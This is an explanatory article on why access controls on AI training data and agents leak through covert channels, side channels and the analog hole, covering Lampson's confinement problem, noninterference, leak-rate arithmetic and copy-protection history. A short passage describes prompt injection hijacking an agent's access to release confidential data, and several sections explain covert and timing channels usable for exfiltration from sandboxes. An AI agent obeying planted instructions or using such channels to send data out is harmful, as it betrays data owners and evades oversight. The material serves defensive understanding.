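# Why data access controls on AI training leak through covert and analog channels

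## What are data access controls in AI, and what is each meant to stop?

Data access controls are rules, enforced by software or hardware, on who or what may read, write or send a given piece of data. They became necessary when people entitled to different things began to share a computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but only the boarding agent may print the whole passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a manager who can decide on it.

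AI developers have extended the idea of data access control. They want rules on which data may train a model, what people may get out of the model, what customers may do with its answers, and what an AI assistant may read and send while it works. What a model keeps of its training data helps explain why these are separate problems.

### Models, weights and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, whose numerical strengths are called weights. Developers train a network by running examples through it and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. In later stages, developers refine the model on data, such as radiological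 images, that they have chosen for a particular purpose.

Training produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights, in which a contract or medical letter from the training data has no separate location. This makes access control difficult, because a permission has to be attached to something. Unlike a file, a fact spread across the weights has no name, owner or list of people who may open it, but it may still appear in the model's answers.

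People use a trained model by giving it a prompt, which can be any input, such as a question, a photograph, or a contract to summarize. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers use the model through a web page or a programming interface. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot recall them afterward.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or email, over many steps. An agent asked to arrange a trip may read the user's calendar, search timetables and fill in a booking form. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting or reaching anything outside it. The sandbox may cut off the internet or limit which files the agent can access.

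### Four boundaries

The earliest controls limit what data may enter training, and are meant to stop excluded material from shaping the model. A newspaper that wants its archive left out can use a small file on its website to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away. It can also sell a licence that allows search but not training. The developer can filter the data it has collected, which Bengio and colleagues say can reduce copyright and privacy violations and examples of dangerous knowledge, among other things.

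Strictly speaking, only the filter is an access control. The crawler file is a request, which a crawler's operator may ignore, and the licence is a promise. Both can still help, since Saltzer and Schroeder remark that some protection can come from outside the computer, from "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences". But neither blocks access to the data when someone breaks the rule.

A different control limits what users can get out of a trained model. It is meant to stop restricted material from reaching people who could not have opened the original. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' letters, which it is entitled to use, so that doctors can draft new ones faster. A receptionist who can use the model should not be able to get a named patient's diagnosis from it.

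Some controls restrict how customers use a model's answers. A company might sell access to a tutoring model on terms that let customers use its explanations in class but not to train a competing product. Such terms are meant to prevent distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model and acquires some of its abilities without access to its weights. The customer is entitled to read every answer, so the company is restricting only the purpose the answers are used for. That purpose becomes visible only later, if ever, and on someone else's computers.

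The last boundary surrounds a running agent. An assistant that sorts a manager's email needs the inbox and perhaps the staff directory, but not the payroll, and it should not send the inbox's contents outside the firm. Everything that leaves a system, including messages, files, network requests and images, is called egress. The assistant's job includes both reading confidential letters and sending email, so a leak that combines the two is hard to catch with a rule about either one.

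### How an access control works

In the standard vocabulary, a subject is a person or program that requests access to an object, which is usually a file or some other resource. The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines access control as granting or denying a subject certain permissions on an object, such as reading or writing it.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe access control as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor has. He may check the visitor's name against a list for that door, or he may check that the visitor carries a ticket that nobody can forge.

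The simplest example is a computer's memory. Each program gets two numbers, a base and a bound, which mark the start and length of the stretch of memory it may use. With a base of 5,000 and a bound of 1,000, a program can read location 5,400 but not location 7,000, because hardware checks every memory reference. Only a supervising program may change the two numbers, so a program can't widen its own stretch.

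Security engineers call a checker of this kind a reference monitor. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces the current US government requirement, requires it to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. The second condition matters most, because the monitor can't stop requests that bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it should refuse access by default. A mistake in a list of permitted users tends to keep out someone who belongs, who then complains, while a mistake in a list of banned users tends to let someone in without anyone noticing. A crawler file that lists unwelcome crawlers by name has this second weakness, because it omits any crawler launched since it was last updated.

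Within its scope the method is strong. If the hospital keeps its letters behind a sound reference monitor, the receptionist will not open them.

### Access and information flow

Access checks restrict the release of information "but not its propagation", according to *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003). Once a program has read a file, the check no longer applies, and the program may pass on what it read in another form, through error or malice. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that an access control cannot solve this by admitting only programs that will not leak, because it has no way to identify them.

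The goal is to control information flow, which occurs whenever what one party can observe depends, by any path, on data held by another. Sabelfeld and Myers use a short program to show that information can flow without being copied. In the program, *h* is a secret number and *l* is a public number that starts at 0. The program sets *l* to 1 if *h* is odd and otherwise does nothing. No instruction copies *h* into *l*, yet anyone who reads *l* afterwards knows whether *h* is odd or even. When *h* is even, the program never writes to *l*, so a checker that monitors for forbidden writes detects nothing, even though the 0 reveals that *h* is even.

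The strict standard for preventing this is noninterference. Write *P*(*h*, *l*) for what an outsider can see when the program runs on secret input *h* and public input *l*. Noninterference requires that

*P*(*h*₁, *l*) = *P*(*h*₂, *l*) for every pair of secrets *h*₁ and *h*₂ and every *l*.

If changing the secret never changes what an outsider can observe, the outsider can infer nothing about the secret, regardless of which files the program opened.

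Useful systems rarely meet this standard. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password guess was right, which gives away information about the password. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov uses this example to explain why designers allow "declassification", the release of a secret through one approved computation only. Trained models are a harder case because training is meant to let the examples change the model, so nobody can require that the examples have no effect. One can at most require a limit on the effect, as in differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much any single training record can change the trained model.

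A more practical approach is to make restrictions travel with the data. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information", giving the example of a client who shares income figures with a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Computer systems do this with labels. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, describes a rule that data may leave only if all recipients have permission to read it. Suppose an agent writes a summary of two memos, one open to Ana and Ben and the other to Ben and Carla. The summary contains information from both, so the agent may send it only to Ben.

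A well-known problem with labels is that they accumulate. Anything computed from a secret becomes secret, as does anything computed from that, until the system is too restrictive to use. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep. It seems worse for language models than for ordinary programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model reads its context as one stream of tokens (fragments of text), which may come from several sources. A cautious tracker therefore has to assume that every source influenced every sentence. One remedy the paper proposes is to replace yes-or-no labels with graded ones, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

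Researchers are nonetheless building on labels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several such systems, including Fides, which tracks restrictions through each round of an agent's work, and SPIDES, which carries labels from the parts of a web page to the agent's clicks and typing. Labels seem to be the right direction for agents, because agents' leaks so often combine permitted steps. But labels also have a limit that predates AI. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that even classic military label-based controls do not cover covert channels.

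### Covert channels and their relatives

A covert channel carries information over a path that was not meant for communication, or not for that content. For example, one program might signal to another by keeping a shared processor busy or leaving it idle, which changes how fast the second program runs. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term in its glossary entry *covert channel*, where two cooperating parties break the security policy in a way that "does not exceed the entities' access authorizations". Even a perfect reference monitor would therefore not block them. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem, which is how to let a program use data while making sure it cannot pass the data on. The harm a covert channel can do depends on its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, measured in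 bits per use or per second.

A side channel is an unintended trace of a system's normal work, such as timing, message size or sound, from which an observer learns something without needing anyone's cooperation. NIST's glossary entry *side channel* lists running time, memory, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Shmatikov's list includes pizza orders at the Pentagon, because a rush of late orders suggests that something is going on, even though nobody in the building intends to signal it.

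Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content so that no one notices it. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. Steganography overlaps with covert channels, and Shmatikov counts it among them. Someone who hides a customer list in a holiday photograph sends the list by a route meant for photographs, not customer lists.

The analog hole, a term from copy protection, is the point at which protected content must be shown or played to a person and can therefore be recorded. The recording doesn't have to be hidden, and a camera pointed at a screen is enough to make it. The system works as intended when it displays the page to an authorised reader, but the new recording carries none of the original restrictions.

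Re-encoding means putting the same information into another form, such as by transcribing speech or paraphrasing a passage. It is an operation rather than a separate route, so it can happen on any of the routes above, and it happens every day for innocent reasons. A rule that names a file, or a filter that looks for a certain string of words, may not apply to the new version, even though a reader would learn the same thing from it.

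### Deliberate, planted and accidental leaks

The same confidential letter can leave a company in the same email for different reasons, and a defence that works in one case may fail in another.

Some leaks are deliberate. An employee with legitimate access may send information out, or someone may build or alter a program to do it. Covert channels and steganography matter most in these leaks, because the sender can choose the form of the message and change it when a defence improves.

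Others start with an outsider who has no access. In a prompt injection, the outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Each access check passes because the agent does have permission, so the outsider in effect gains the agent's access. Designers can teach a system to resist known wordings, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks can get past defences tuned to fixed templates. Sabelfeld and Myers describe confidentiality as keeping information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity as keeping it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Prompt injection violates integrity by getting the outsider's instructions into the model, in order to make the model release confidential data.

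Some leaks are unintentional. An agent may drift from its task, or take a series of steps that are each harmless but unsafe in combination. A model may repeat a private detail from its training because the detail happened to fit the question. Simple checks are more likely to catch these leaks than deliberate ones, because nobody is trying to hide them. But there is also nobody to deter, and the leaks may go unnoticed.

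Saltzer and Schroeder observed that security is "a negative kind of requirement", because showing that a system is secure means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Sabelfeld and Myers add that any such demonstration holds only relative to what an attacker can observe. A list of files and destinations is finite, but the forms a piece of information can take may not be. Each of the four boundaries therefore raises the question of whether anyone can enforce it once the information can change form.

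## Why can a program that obeys every access rule still leak, and how much?

A covert channel breaks no access rule because it carries information through things the rule's designers did not think to list. One program can change many such things in ways another can notice, including the free space on a disk, the time a job takes and the size of a bill.

### The customer and the service

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the confinement problem, in which a customer wants to process private data with a service, a program that belongs to somebody else. For instance, a small firm might run its accounts through a tax program. A firm that sends its contracts to a rented AI model is in much the same position. The operating system can keep the service away from every file the firm has not handed over, but the service may still pass the accounts to its owner.

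Lampson pointed out that a leak is harder to deal with than a service that does its job badly. If the tax program gets the sums wrong, the firm can use them as evidence and ask for its money back. A leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

The note lists seven possible leaks. A service that keeps data between runs can store the accounts until its owner next calls it. It can write them to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends, or send them in a message to another program that the owner is running. An operating system can block these four leaks, the crudest on the list, because each uses something that an access rule can specify.

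File locks are a harder case, because a service can leak through them while reading only what it is allowed to read. Many systems lock a file while a program is reading it, so that no other program can change it halfway through. Suppose the service is allowed to read a file that the service's owner can write to. The owner's attempt to write fails if the service has the file open and succeeds if it doesn't, so the owner learns one bit, a single yes or no.

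The service can also signal by varying the load it puts on a shared machine. Lampson accepted that this signal would be noisy and perhaps very slow, but said a suitable code would still get the message through reliably as long as the effect was not zero.

Then there is the bill, which has to reach the owner because the owner wants to be paid. Suppose the tax program can charge any whole number of dollars from 1 to 16. Four yes-or-no choices have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes, so one bill can carry

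log₂(16) = 4 bits.

If the program's author has fixed a code in advance, a charge of $11 could mean that the firm's profits fell in the eleventh of 16 bands, while the firm sees only a bill for a plausible amount. Twelve monthly bills, at 4 bits each, would carry 48 bits. Finer pricing would leak more. A charge in whole cents up to $100 has 10,000 possible values, so each bill could carry a little over 13 bits.

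Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can alter and an outsider can read, including files and their locks. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry some information but can also leak information they weren't meant to carry. Covert channels, in his narrow sense, are not meant to carry information at all, and his example was the load on the machine.

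Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that people now call storage and timing channels covert, and treat the misuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". In information hiding, a message can be hidden in permitted content so well that no filter can detect it.

### Four rules and what they cost

Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one run to the next, which he thought easy to arrange. He then proposed four rules.

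*Total isolation* forbids the program from calling any other program. This is enough to confine it, but Lampson called the rule impractical. "Any other program" includes the operating system, so the program could not read from a disk or even share a processor.

*Transitivity* is more permissive. The service may call other programs if each is either confined too or trusted not to leak. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and somebody has to justify that trust by finding every path through it. Lampson believed the number of paths was finite but doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. That doubt seems to me the most consequential admission in the note, because each remaining rule applies only to channels that somebody has found.

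A storage channel can be easy to close once someone has found it. With the file lock, the system can copy the file when the owner tries to write to it. The service goes on reading the copy and the owner's write succeeds, so the owner learns nothing from it.

*Masking* deals with the bill by requiring the customer to determine everything the service puts into a legitimate or covert channel. Lampson admitted that letting customers set their own bills sounds absurd, but pointed out that industrial purchase orders work this way, with the buyer stating a price that the seller may refuse. If the tax program's published rate is $2 a page and the firm submits five pages, the bill is $10, and the program can't change it. The drawback is that the seller can't charge for anything that only the program can measure, such as how complicated the accounts were.

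*Enforcement* requires the operating system to hold the service to the customer's specification. If the customer has specified ten minutes of processor time and the job takes four, the system must make it look like ten. Lampson suggested slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity. This is simple in concept but may use a lot of resources, so he offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the channel's capacity.

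Two years later, Lipner reached a similar conclusion in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. He wrote that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, *Confinement*, 2007). Hook attributes the problem to resource sharing, because the more efficiently programs share a machine, the greater the risk that one can signal to another.

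### A kernel with a proof and a leak

The confinement problem was most acute on military computers, where one machine might hold both secret and unclassified files and serve people with different clearances. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation wrote the mathematical model that became the standard answer. The Bell-LaPadula model gives every file and running program a security level. Its two main rules are that a program may not read a file above its own level and may not write to a file below it.

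The ban on writing down guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something else. A word processor might try to copy a top-secret plan into an unclassified file while its user, who is loyal and cleared for the plan, types a letter. The Bell-LaPadula rules would block the copy.

Millen was at Mitre when a team there was building a kernel for a PDP-11/45 minicomputer. A kernel is the small core of an operating system that makes the security decisions. Millen had just proved mathematically that this one satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model when its designer, Lee Schiller, explained at a meeting how a high-level program could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The low-level program could tell whether any space was left by asking for some. Millen recalls finding this "profoundly disturbing".

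The proof was correct. The high-level program had not written to a low-level file, and the low-level program had not read a high-level one. The leak went through the remaining quota, which was not one of the objects the model protected. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes much the same leak on Multics, a large multi-user system, where the signal was whether a disk was full.

Designers could add the quota to the list of protected objects, and they did make repairs of this kind, but the list has no natural end. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, remarks that even an error message refusing access is a source of information. I think Rushby (1981) gives the best short diagnosis in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*: kernels that only check permissions protect the "physical representations of information, rather than information itself".

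Timing adds more channels to the list. T. H. Van Vleck recalls on the history site Multicians that in about 1976 he told a colleague, Bob Mullen, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed him two programs running on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Whatever Van Vleck typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X where a letter had been lost. The sending program signaled by either reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file. The receiving program timed its own reads of those pages, which were faster if the pages were already in memory.

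Both programs were reading the clock and a file that anyone could read. Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel between them. Closing this channel would have required extra bookkeeping and disk reads. Hiding the clock would have restricted what legitimate programs could do.

Van Vleck's preferred remedy was to keep Trojan horses off the machine by letting secret-level users run only programs that someone had examined. This works for a stable set of programs, but Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, point out that it also rules out compilers, command interpreters and anything else that can create new code after the examination. It would also rule out an AI agent that writes and runs its own code.

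### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a better definition of security, which covers the quota, the lock and the page of memory without anyone having to list them. This original version of noninterference applies to a whole machine on which many people issue commands, whereas the version that Sabelfeld and Myers use, given earlier, applies to a single program with a secret input.

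Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users, and write *w*ᵤ for what user *u* sees after the machine has carried it out. Let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from a group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if

*w*ᵤ = *P*(*w*)ᵤ for every possible sequence *w*.

In words, user *u* would see exactly the same thing if the people in *G* had never touched the machine.

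The Mitre kernel fails this test. In one history, a high-level program fills the disk, a low-level program asks for space, and the kernel refuses. With the high-level commands deleted, the same request succeeds. The high-level program has changed what the low-level user sees, so it has interfered. The test detects this without any specific rule about disks or quotas.

An example from Goguen and Meseguer shows how strict this is. Suppose the commands that create, change and delete a certain file must not interfere with some user, and the file did not exist at the start. The machine must then always report to that user that the file does not exist, even after someone creates it.

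Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains why access models miss such cases. These models define security by describing a mechanism for enforcing it, so they offer no guidance where the mechanism falls short. A designer can also build a system that follows an access policy literally but is obviously insecure. Noninterference specifies the result the designer must achieve and leaves the choice of mechanism open.

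Nobody can check every possible sequence of commands one by one, because there is no limit to their length. Rushby sets out a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which reduces the job to checking single steps. The analyst first groups together all the states of the machine that look alike to the low-level user. Three conditions are then sufficient:

- Any two states in the same group give the low-level user the same answers.
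- Any action that starts from two states in the same group ends in two states that again share a group.
- No high-level action moves the machine out of the group it is in.

If each step leaves the low-level user's view unchanged, so does any sequence of steps. The quota breaks the conditions because the low-level user gets different answers when the disk is full and when it has room, so the two states belong in different groups, and the high-level program can move the machine between them.

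The definition rules out leaks only through what the model includes as visible to users. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their model includes everything the system shows to users, and they set aside whatever users might learn in other ways. If an analyst records the content of each answer but not how long it took, Mullen's two programs will pass. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues later compared the noninterference specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what each proof guarantees.

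### Measuring a leak

Noninterference gives only a yes or a no. To compare leaks, one needs a quantity, and Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides it.

Let *X* be what the sender puts into a channel and *Y* what the receiver observes. The receiver's uncertainty about *X* beforehand is its entropy,

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of *X* and *p*(*x*) is the probability of each. For a bill with 16 equally likely amounts this comes to 4 bits, as before. If the bill is nearly always $5, the entropy is much lower, because the receiver could have guessed.

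Write *H*(*X*|*Y*) for the uncertainty that remains after the receiver has seen *Y*. The difference is the mutual information, the amount that got across:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

A sender can choose how often to use each signal, and some choices get more across than others. The capacity is the best that any choice can achieve:

*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*), over all probability distributions of *X*.

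The maximum is the right measure for security because, as Millen observes, a Trojan horse would be designed to use the coding that transmits the most information. Millen also proved that if one user does not interfere with another, then *I*(*X*;*Y*) = 0, provided that the first user's commands are independent of everyone else's.

Millen's worked example is a machine with a single switch that every user can flip and every user can see. To send a 1 the sender flips it, and to send a 0 the sender leaves it alone. Other people are flipping it too. Suppose that, between one observation and the next, these strangers make an odd number of flips a quarter of the time. The receiver then reads the wrong value in 25% of cases. For this channel Millen derives *C* = 1 − *H*(*q*), where *H*(*q*) is the entropy of an event with probability *q*. Here

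*H*(0.25) = −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81,

so *C* ≈ 0.19 bit per use. Noise that corrupts a quarter of the signals has removed about four-fifths of the capacity.

If the strangers make an odd number of flips exactly half the time, the capacity falls to zero, because what the receiver sees no longer depends on what the sender did. The machine still fails the noninterference test, because deleting the sender's flips changes the position of the switch. Millen therefore calls noninterference pessimistic. I am not sure this pessimism is a fault, because noise from other users protects a secret only while the receiver can neither see nor control what they do. A receiver who learns how many times the strangers flipped the switch can correct for it and recover the full bit.

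Converting capacity per use into a leak rate requires knowing how long each use takes. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) divide the mutual information by the average time per signal, then take the maximum of that ratio. Their formula shows that a defender can reduce the leak rate by slowing the signals down or adding noise.

Proctor and Neumann calculated how long someone would need to get the answer to a single classified yes-or-no question despite such defences. In one of their examples, the channel appears to carry one bit a second but is so noisy that it delivers only a millionth of a bit of usable information in that time, so the answer takes almost 12 days. In another, the sender can transmit only one bit every thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits arrive wrong. This channel is much slower but also less noisy, so a receiver who collects the answer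 repeatedly and accepts the more frequent version can reach 99% confidence in about five hours.

The five-hour figure is longer than capacity alone would suggest. At 0.19 bit per use, one bit would take a little over five uses, or about an hour and a half. That rate applies to long messages, in which a good code protects many bits at once. A sender with a single bit can do little except repeat it.

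### The Orange Book and its critics

The US Department of Defense had to decide how much leakage to accept in the computers it bought. Its evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, contains three thresholds:

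- Above 100 bits per second, the rate is "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it did not seem appropriate to call a system secure if it leaked as fast as a common device printed.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most applications.
- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to record use of the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a significant leak.

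Some leaks were tolerated because, according to the guideline, slow channels are deeply ingrained in the design of such systems, and the techniques that reduce them often make the machine slower for legitimate users.

People have sometimes read these numbers as firmer than they are. Proctor and Neumann state that a system in class B2, one of the higher grades, must avoid storage channels faster than 1 bit per second. But according to the guideline itself, removing all of these channels may be impractical, in which case their use should be recorded. The book did require B2 developers to search thoroughly for storage channels and estimate how fast each could run. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1, the top class, added formal methods.

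Proctor and Neumann thought it was a mistake to tolerate slow channels. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly a secret gets out rather than whether it does. They suspected developers of assuming that spies would find a slow channel too tedious and would bribe someone instead. They accepted that a slow channel is harmless if the data stops being secret before it arrives, as with some battlefield information, or if everyone on the system has clearance for everything on it. It may also be tolerable if the owner can put a price on the data and the leak would cost less than closing the channel, though they considered pricing foolish for national security secrets.

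Proctor and Neumann proposed instead to stop sharing resources in ways that reveal who is using them. The simplest method gives each security level fixed slots of processor time. If the secret-level programs don't use their slot, the processor sits idle, and the unclassified programs can't detect it. Giving them the idle time would be more efficient, but it would leak information about the secret-level programs' activity. Even a processor so fast that it never ran out of time would not justify sharing, they argue, because fixed slots would then work just as well.

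For whole systems, they recommended separate processors for each level, with specially designed disks and network connections between them. Nobody built the disk-sharing system they proposed, and Millen suspects this is because no sponsor wanted to give up the comforting belief that it was impossible.

Moskowitz and Kang, by contrast, argued that designers could never remove covert channels completely from practical systems. Their example is a payroll system in which an unclassified program calls a secret one to calculate the week's pay from the hours worked, then resets the hours to zero. The unclassified program must wait for a report that the calculation has finished, but the secret program can send a signal by varying when it reports. If the designer removes the report, the unclassified program may reset the hours before the secret program has used them. Keeping old copies of the hours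 helps only until the storage fills up.

The two papers disagree less on this point than their titles suggest. Proctor and Neumann concede that a practical system apparently cannot send data reliably from a low level to a high one without a covert channel. The papers differ more over how many applications need such transfers.

Adding noise also makes a system slower, and Moskowitz and Kang calculate how much slower for a database in which 15 users must all agree before an update goes through. A disloyal user can signal by voting no. If the designer masks the signal by making every user vote no at random one time in ten, the channel carries about 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1. But an honest update then needs 1/0.9¹⁵ attempts on average, or almost five. If the users vote no at random three times in ten, it needs more than 200.

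Moskowitz and Kang's pump is a better design for some cases. It holds messages on their way from the low level to the high level and sends the acknowledgements itself, delaying each one by a random amount based on how quickly the high level has been responding lately. The acknowledgement still confirms that the message is safe, but it reveals much less about what the high-level program is doing at that moment. When both sides work at about the same speed, the pump reduces performance only slightly.

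### Small secrets and large files

Moskowitz and Kang's more lasting contribution was to show that a channel with zero capacity can still leak a secret. They imagine a noiseless channel that slows down as the sender uses it. The first bit takes 1 clock tick, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), shrinks towards zero as the message grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They add a starker case, a channel that transmits 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, which also has zero capacity.

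They proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. The designer decides how many bits, leaked how quickly and how accurately, would do harm. For instance, a rule might forbid the system from leaking a 10-bit message in less than a week with more than 90% accuracy. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive data.

This describes the slowing channel more fairly. The slowdown is useless as a guarantee for a 4-bit secret but protects a longer one quite well. If each tick lasts a second, leaking 4 bits takes 15 seconds, 20 bits takes 12 days and 30 bits takes 34 years. An average rate doesn't show how long a particular secret would take to leak.

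The Orange Book's thresholds are steady rates, which makes them simpler to judge. Millen asks how long a 512-bit encryption key, which may be the most valuable thing on the machine, would stay secret at 1 bit per second. The whole key would leak in 512 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes. Leaking one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, at the same rate would take about 250,000 years. The table gives the times for a noiseless channel at each of the three thresholds.

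| Rate | Yes-or-no answer | 512-bit key | One-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 5 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | 1 second | 8.5 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 85 minutes | 2.5 million years |

A channel at the lowest threshold, below which the guideline doesn't call for a record, can still leak a key in an afternoon. At the highest threshold, leaking the terabyte would take too long to matter. Hardware changes have increased leak rates, and Millen mentions nearly unavoidable channels that carry thousands of bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, the key takes half a second to leak, but the terabyte still takes about 250 years.

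These channels are hard to use. Somebody has to plant a program that can find the secret, encode it and send it slowly to another program, without either one setting off an alarm. For years nobody would say publicly whether anyone had done this outside a laboratory. Millen reports that Bob Morris finally answered with a single "Yes" at a workshop.

A rate limit low enough to keep a large archive of training data from leaking in any useful time would still let out a small secret, such as a password, a diagnosis or the answer to one question, unless the secret expires before the channel can deliver it. The same is true of the limits that designers now place on what an AI agent can send out of its sandbox.

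## Why did copy protection fail where people see and hear the work?

A defender can often protect a large file from a covert channel by slowing the channel down or adding noise to it, but a film studio can't do this because the channel is the film itself. Buyers pay for two hours of clear picture and sound at full speed, and a camera and microphone can record whatever the buyers see and hear.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says this analog hole exists because "our senses are analog". A disc can store a film as encrypted numbers, but the player has to decrypt them before anyone can watch the film. The screen and speakers then turn the numbers into unencrypted light and sound, which another machine can turn back into numbers.

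Ordinary encryption avoids this problem because the sender and the recipient have the same goal. A bank and its customer both want to keep a statement away from strangers, who have no key. A studio, however, has to give the key to the person it wants to stop from copying the film. The key is sealed inside a player, but that person keeps the player at home.

Studios put most of their effort into protecting the connection between the player and the screen, because a recorder plugged in there makes a much cleaner copy than a camera pointed at the screen.

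### Protecting the signal

In the mid-1980s, Macrovision began selling studios a distortion to add to videocassettes. The distortion sat in a part of the signal that televisions don't display, so viewers saw a normal picture. But it disrupted the circuit that sets a video recorder's recording level, so copies came out unstable or too dark. This worked only as long as recorders and televisions reacted differently to the same signal. Some recorders were unaffected, and shops sold boxes that cleaned up the signal. In 1998 Congress required new videocassette recorders to respond to the distortion, but discs and hard drives soon replaced cassettes.

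Music companies tried adding a watermark to the sound itself, a change too slight for listeners to notice but one that a detector can find. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry consortium, apparently wanted music players to reject any watermarked song that had been compressed, as most music sent over the internet was. In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat four of its watermarks without spoiling the music. Entrants had about three weeks and no documentation, but they could submit attempts to an automatic checker.

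*Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that the checker accepted the team's attempts against all four. It adds that a real infringer would have had more information than SDMI gave the team and would have ignored the deadline. In April 2001, SDMI's lawyer warned the team that disclosing its findings could expose it to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. This 1998 law restricts the breaking of copy protection, and copyright owners have since invoked it in disputes over AI training. The team presented the paper later that year at the USENIX Security Symposium, as IT World Canada reported.

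HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts the digital signal on the cable between a player and a screen, but it doesn't protect the picture once the screen displays it. Each licensed device has its own keys, all derived from one master key, and the licensing body can blacklist the keys of a compromised device. In September 2010 an unknown person published the master key, which Intel confirmed was genuine. Anyone with the master key could generate valid new device keys, so blacklisting old ones no longer achieved much.

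For free television, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose a label, the "broadcast flag", instead of encryption. The flag was a code in the digital broadcast, and the FCC required receivers made from July 2005 onwards to recognise it and block redistribution of the programme. Nine library and consumer groups sued. One of their examples was a university library that helped a Spanish teacher put short clips of a talk show online for distance students.

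In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), a federal appeals court struck down the broadcast flag rule. Congress had let the FCC regulate receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast, but the flag took effect afterwards. The court did not consider whether the flag would have worked, so the case is weak evidence about the technology. A Senate Commerce Committee hearing later considered whether Congress should give the FCC the power to require the flag.

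### The bill to plug the analog hole

None of this dealt with the older analog sockets on players and television boxes. In December 2005, U.S. Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers proposed the *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005* to control what people could plug into those sockets. The bill covered hardware that records an analog video signal or converts it to digital form, such as a DVD recorder or a computer's video capture card. It banned making, importing or selling such a device unless the device looked for two marks in the signal and obeyed them.

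One mark, CGMS-A, is a short code that accompanies the picture and specifies how much copying the owner allows. The other, VEIL (Video Encoded Invisible Light), is a watermark in the picture, which the bill used to detect tampering. If a device found VEIL but no CGMS-A code, it had to treat the code as removed and the programme as one that nobody may copy. If it found neither mark, it applied no protection.

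Viewers could pause a programme marked against copying, but the device could store each piece of video for only 90 minutes before destroying it. A second setting let viewers record a programme but not copy the recording. A third allowed copying but not redistribution beyond the home, which the bill defined to include the family's car, boat and second house.

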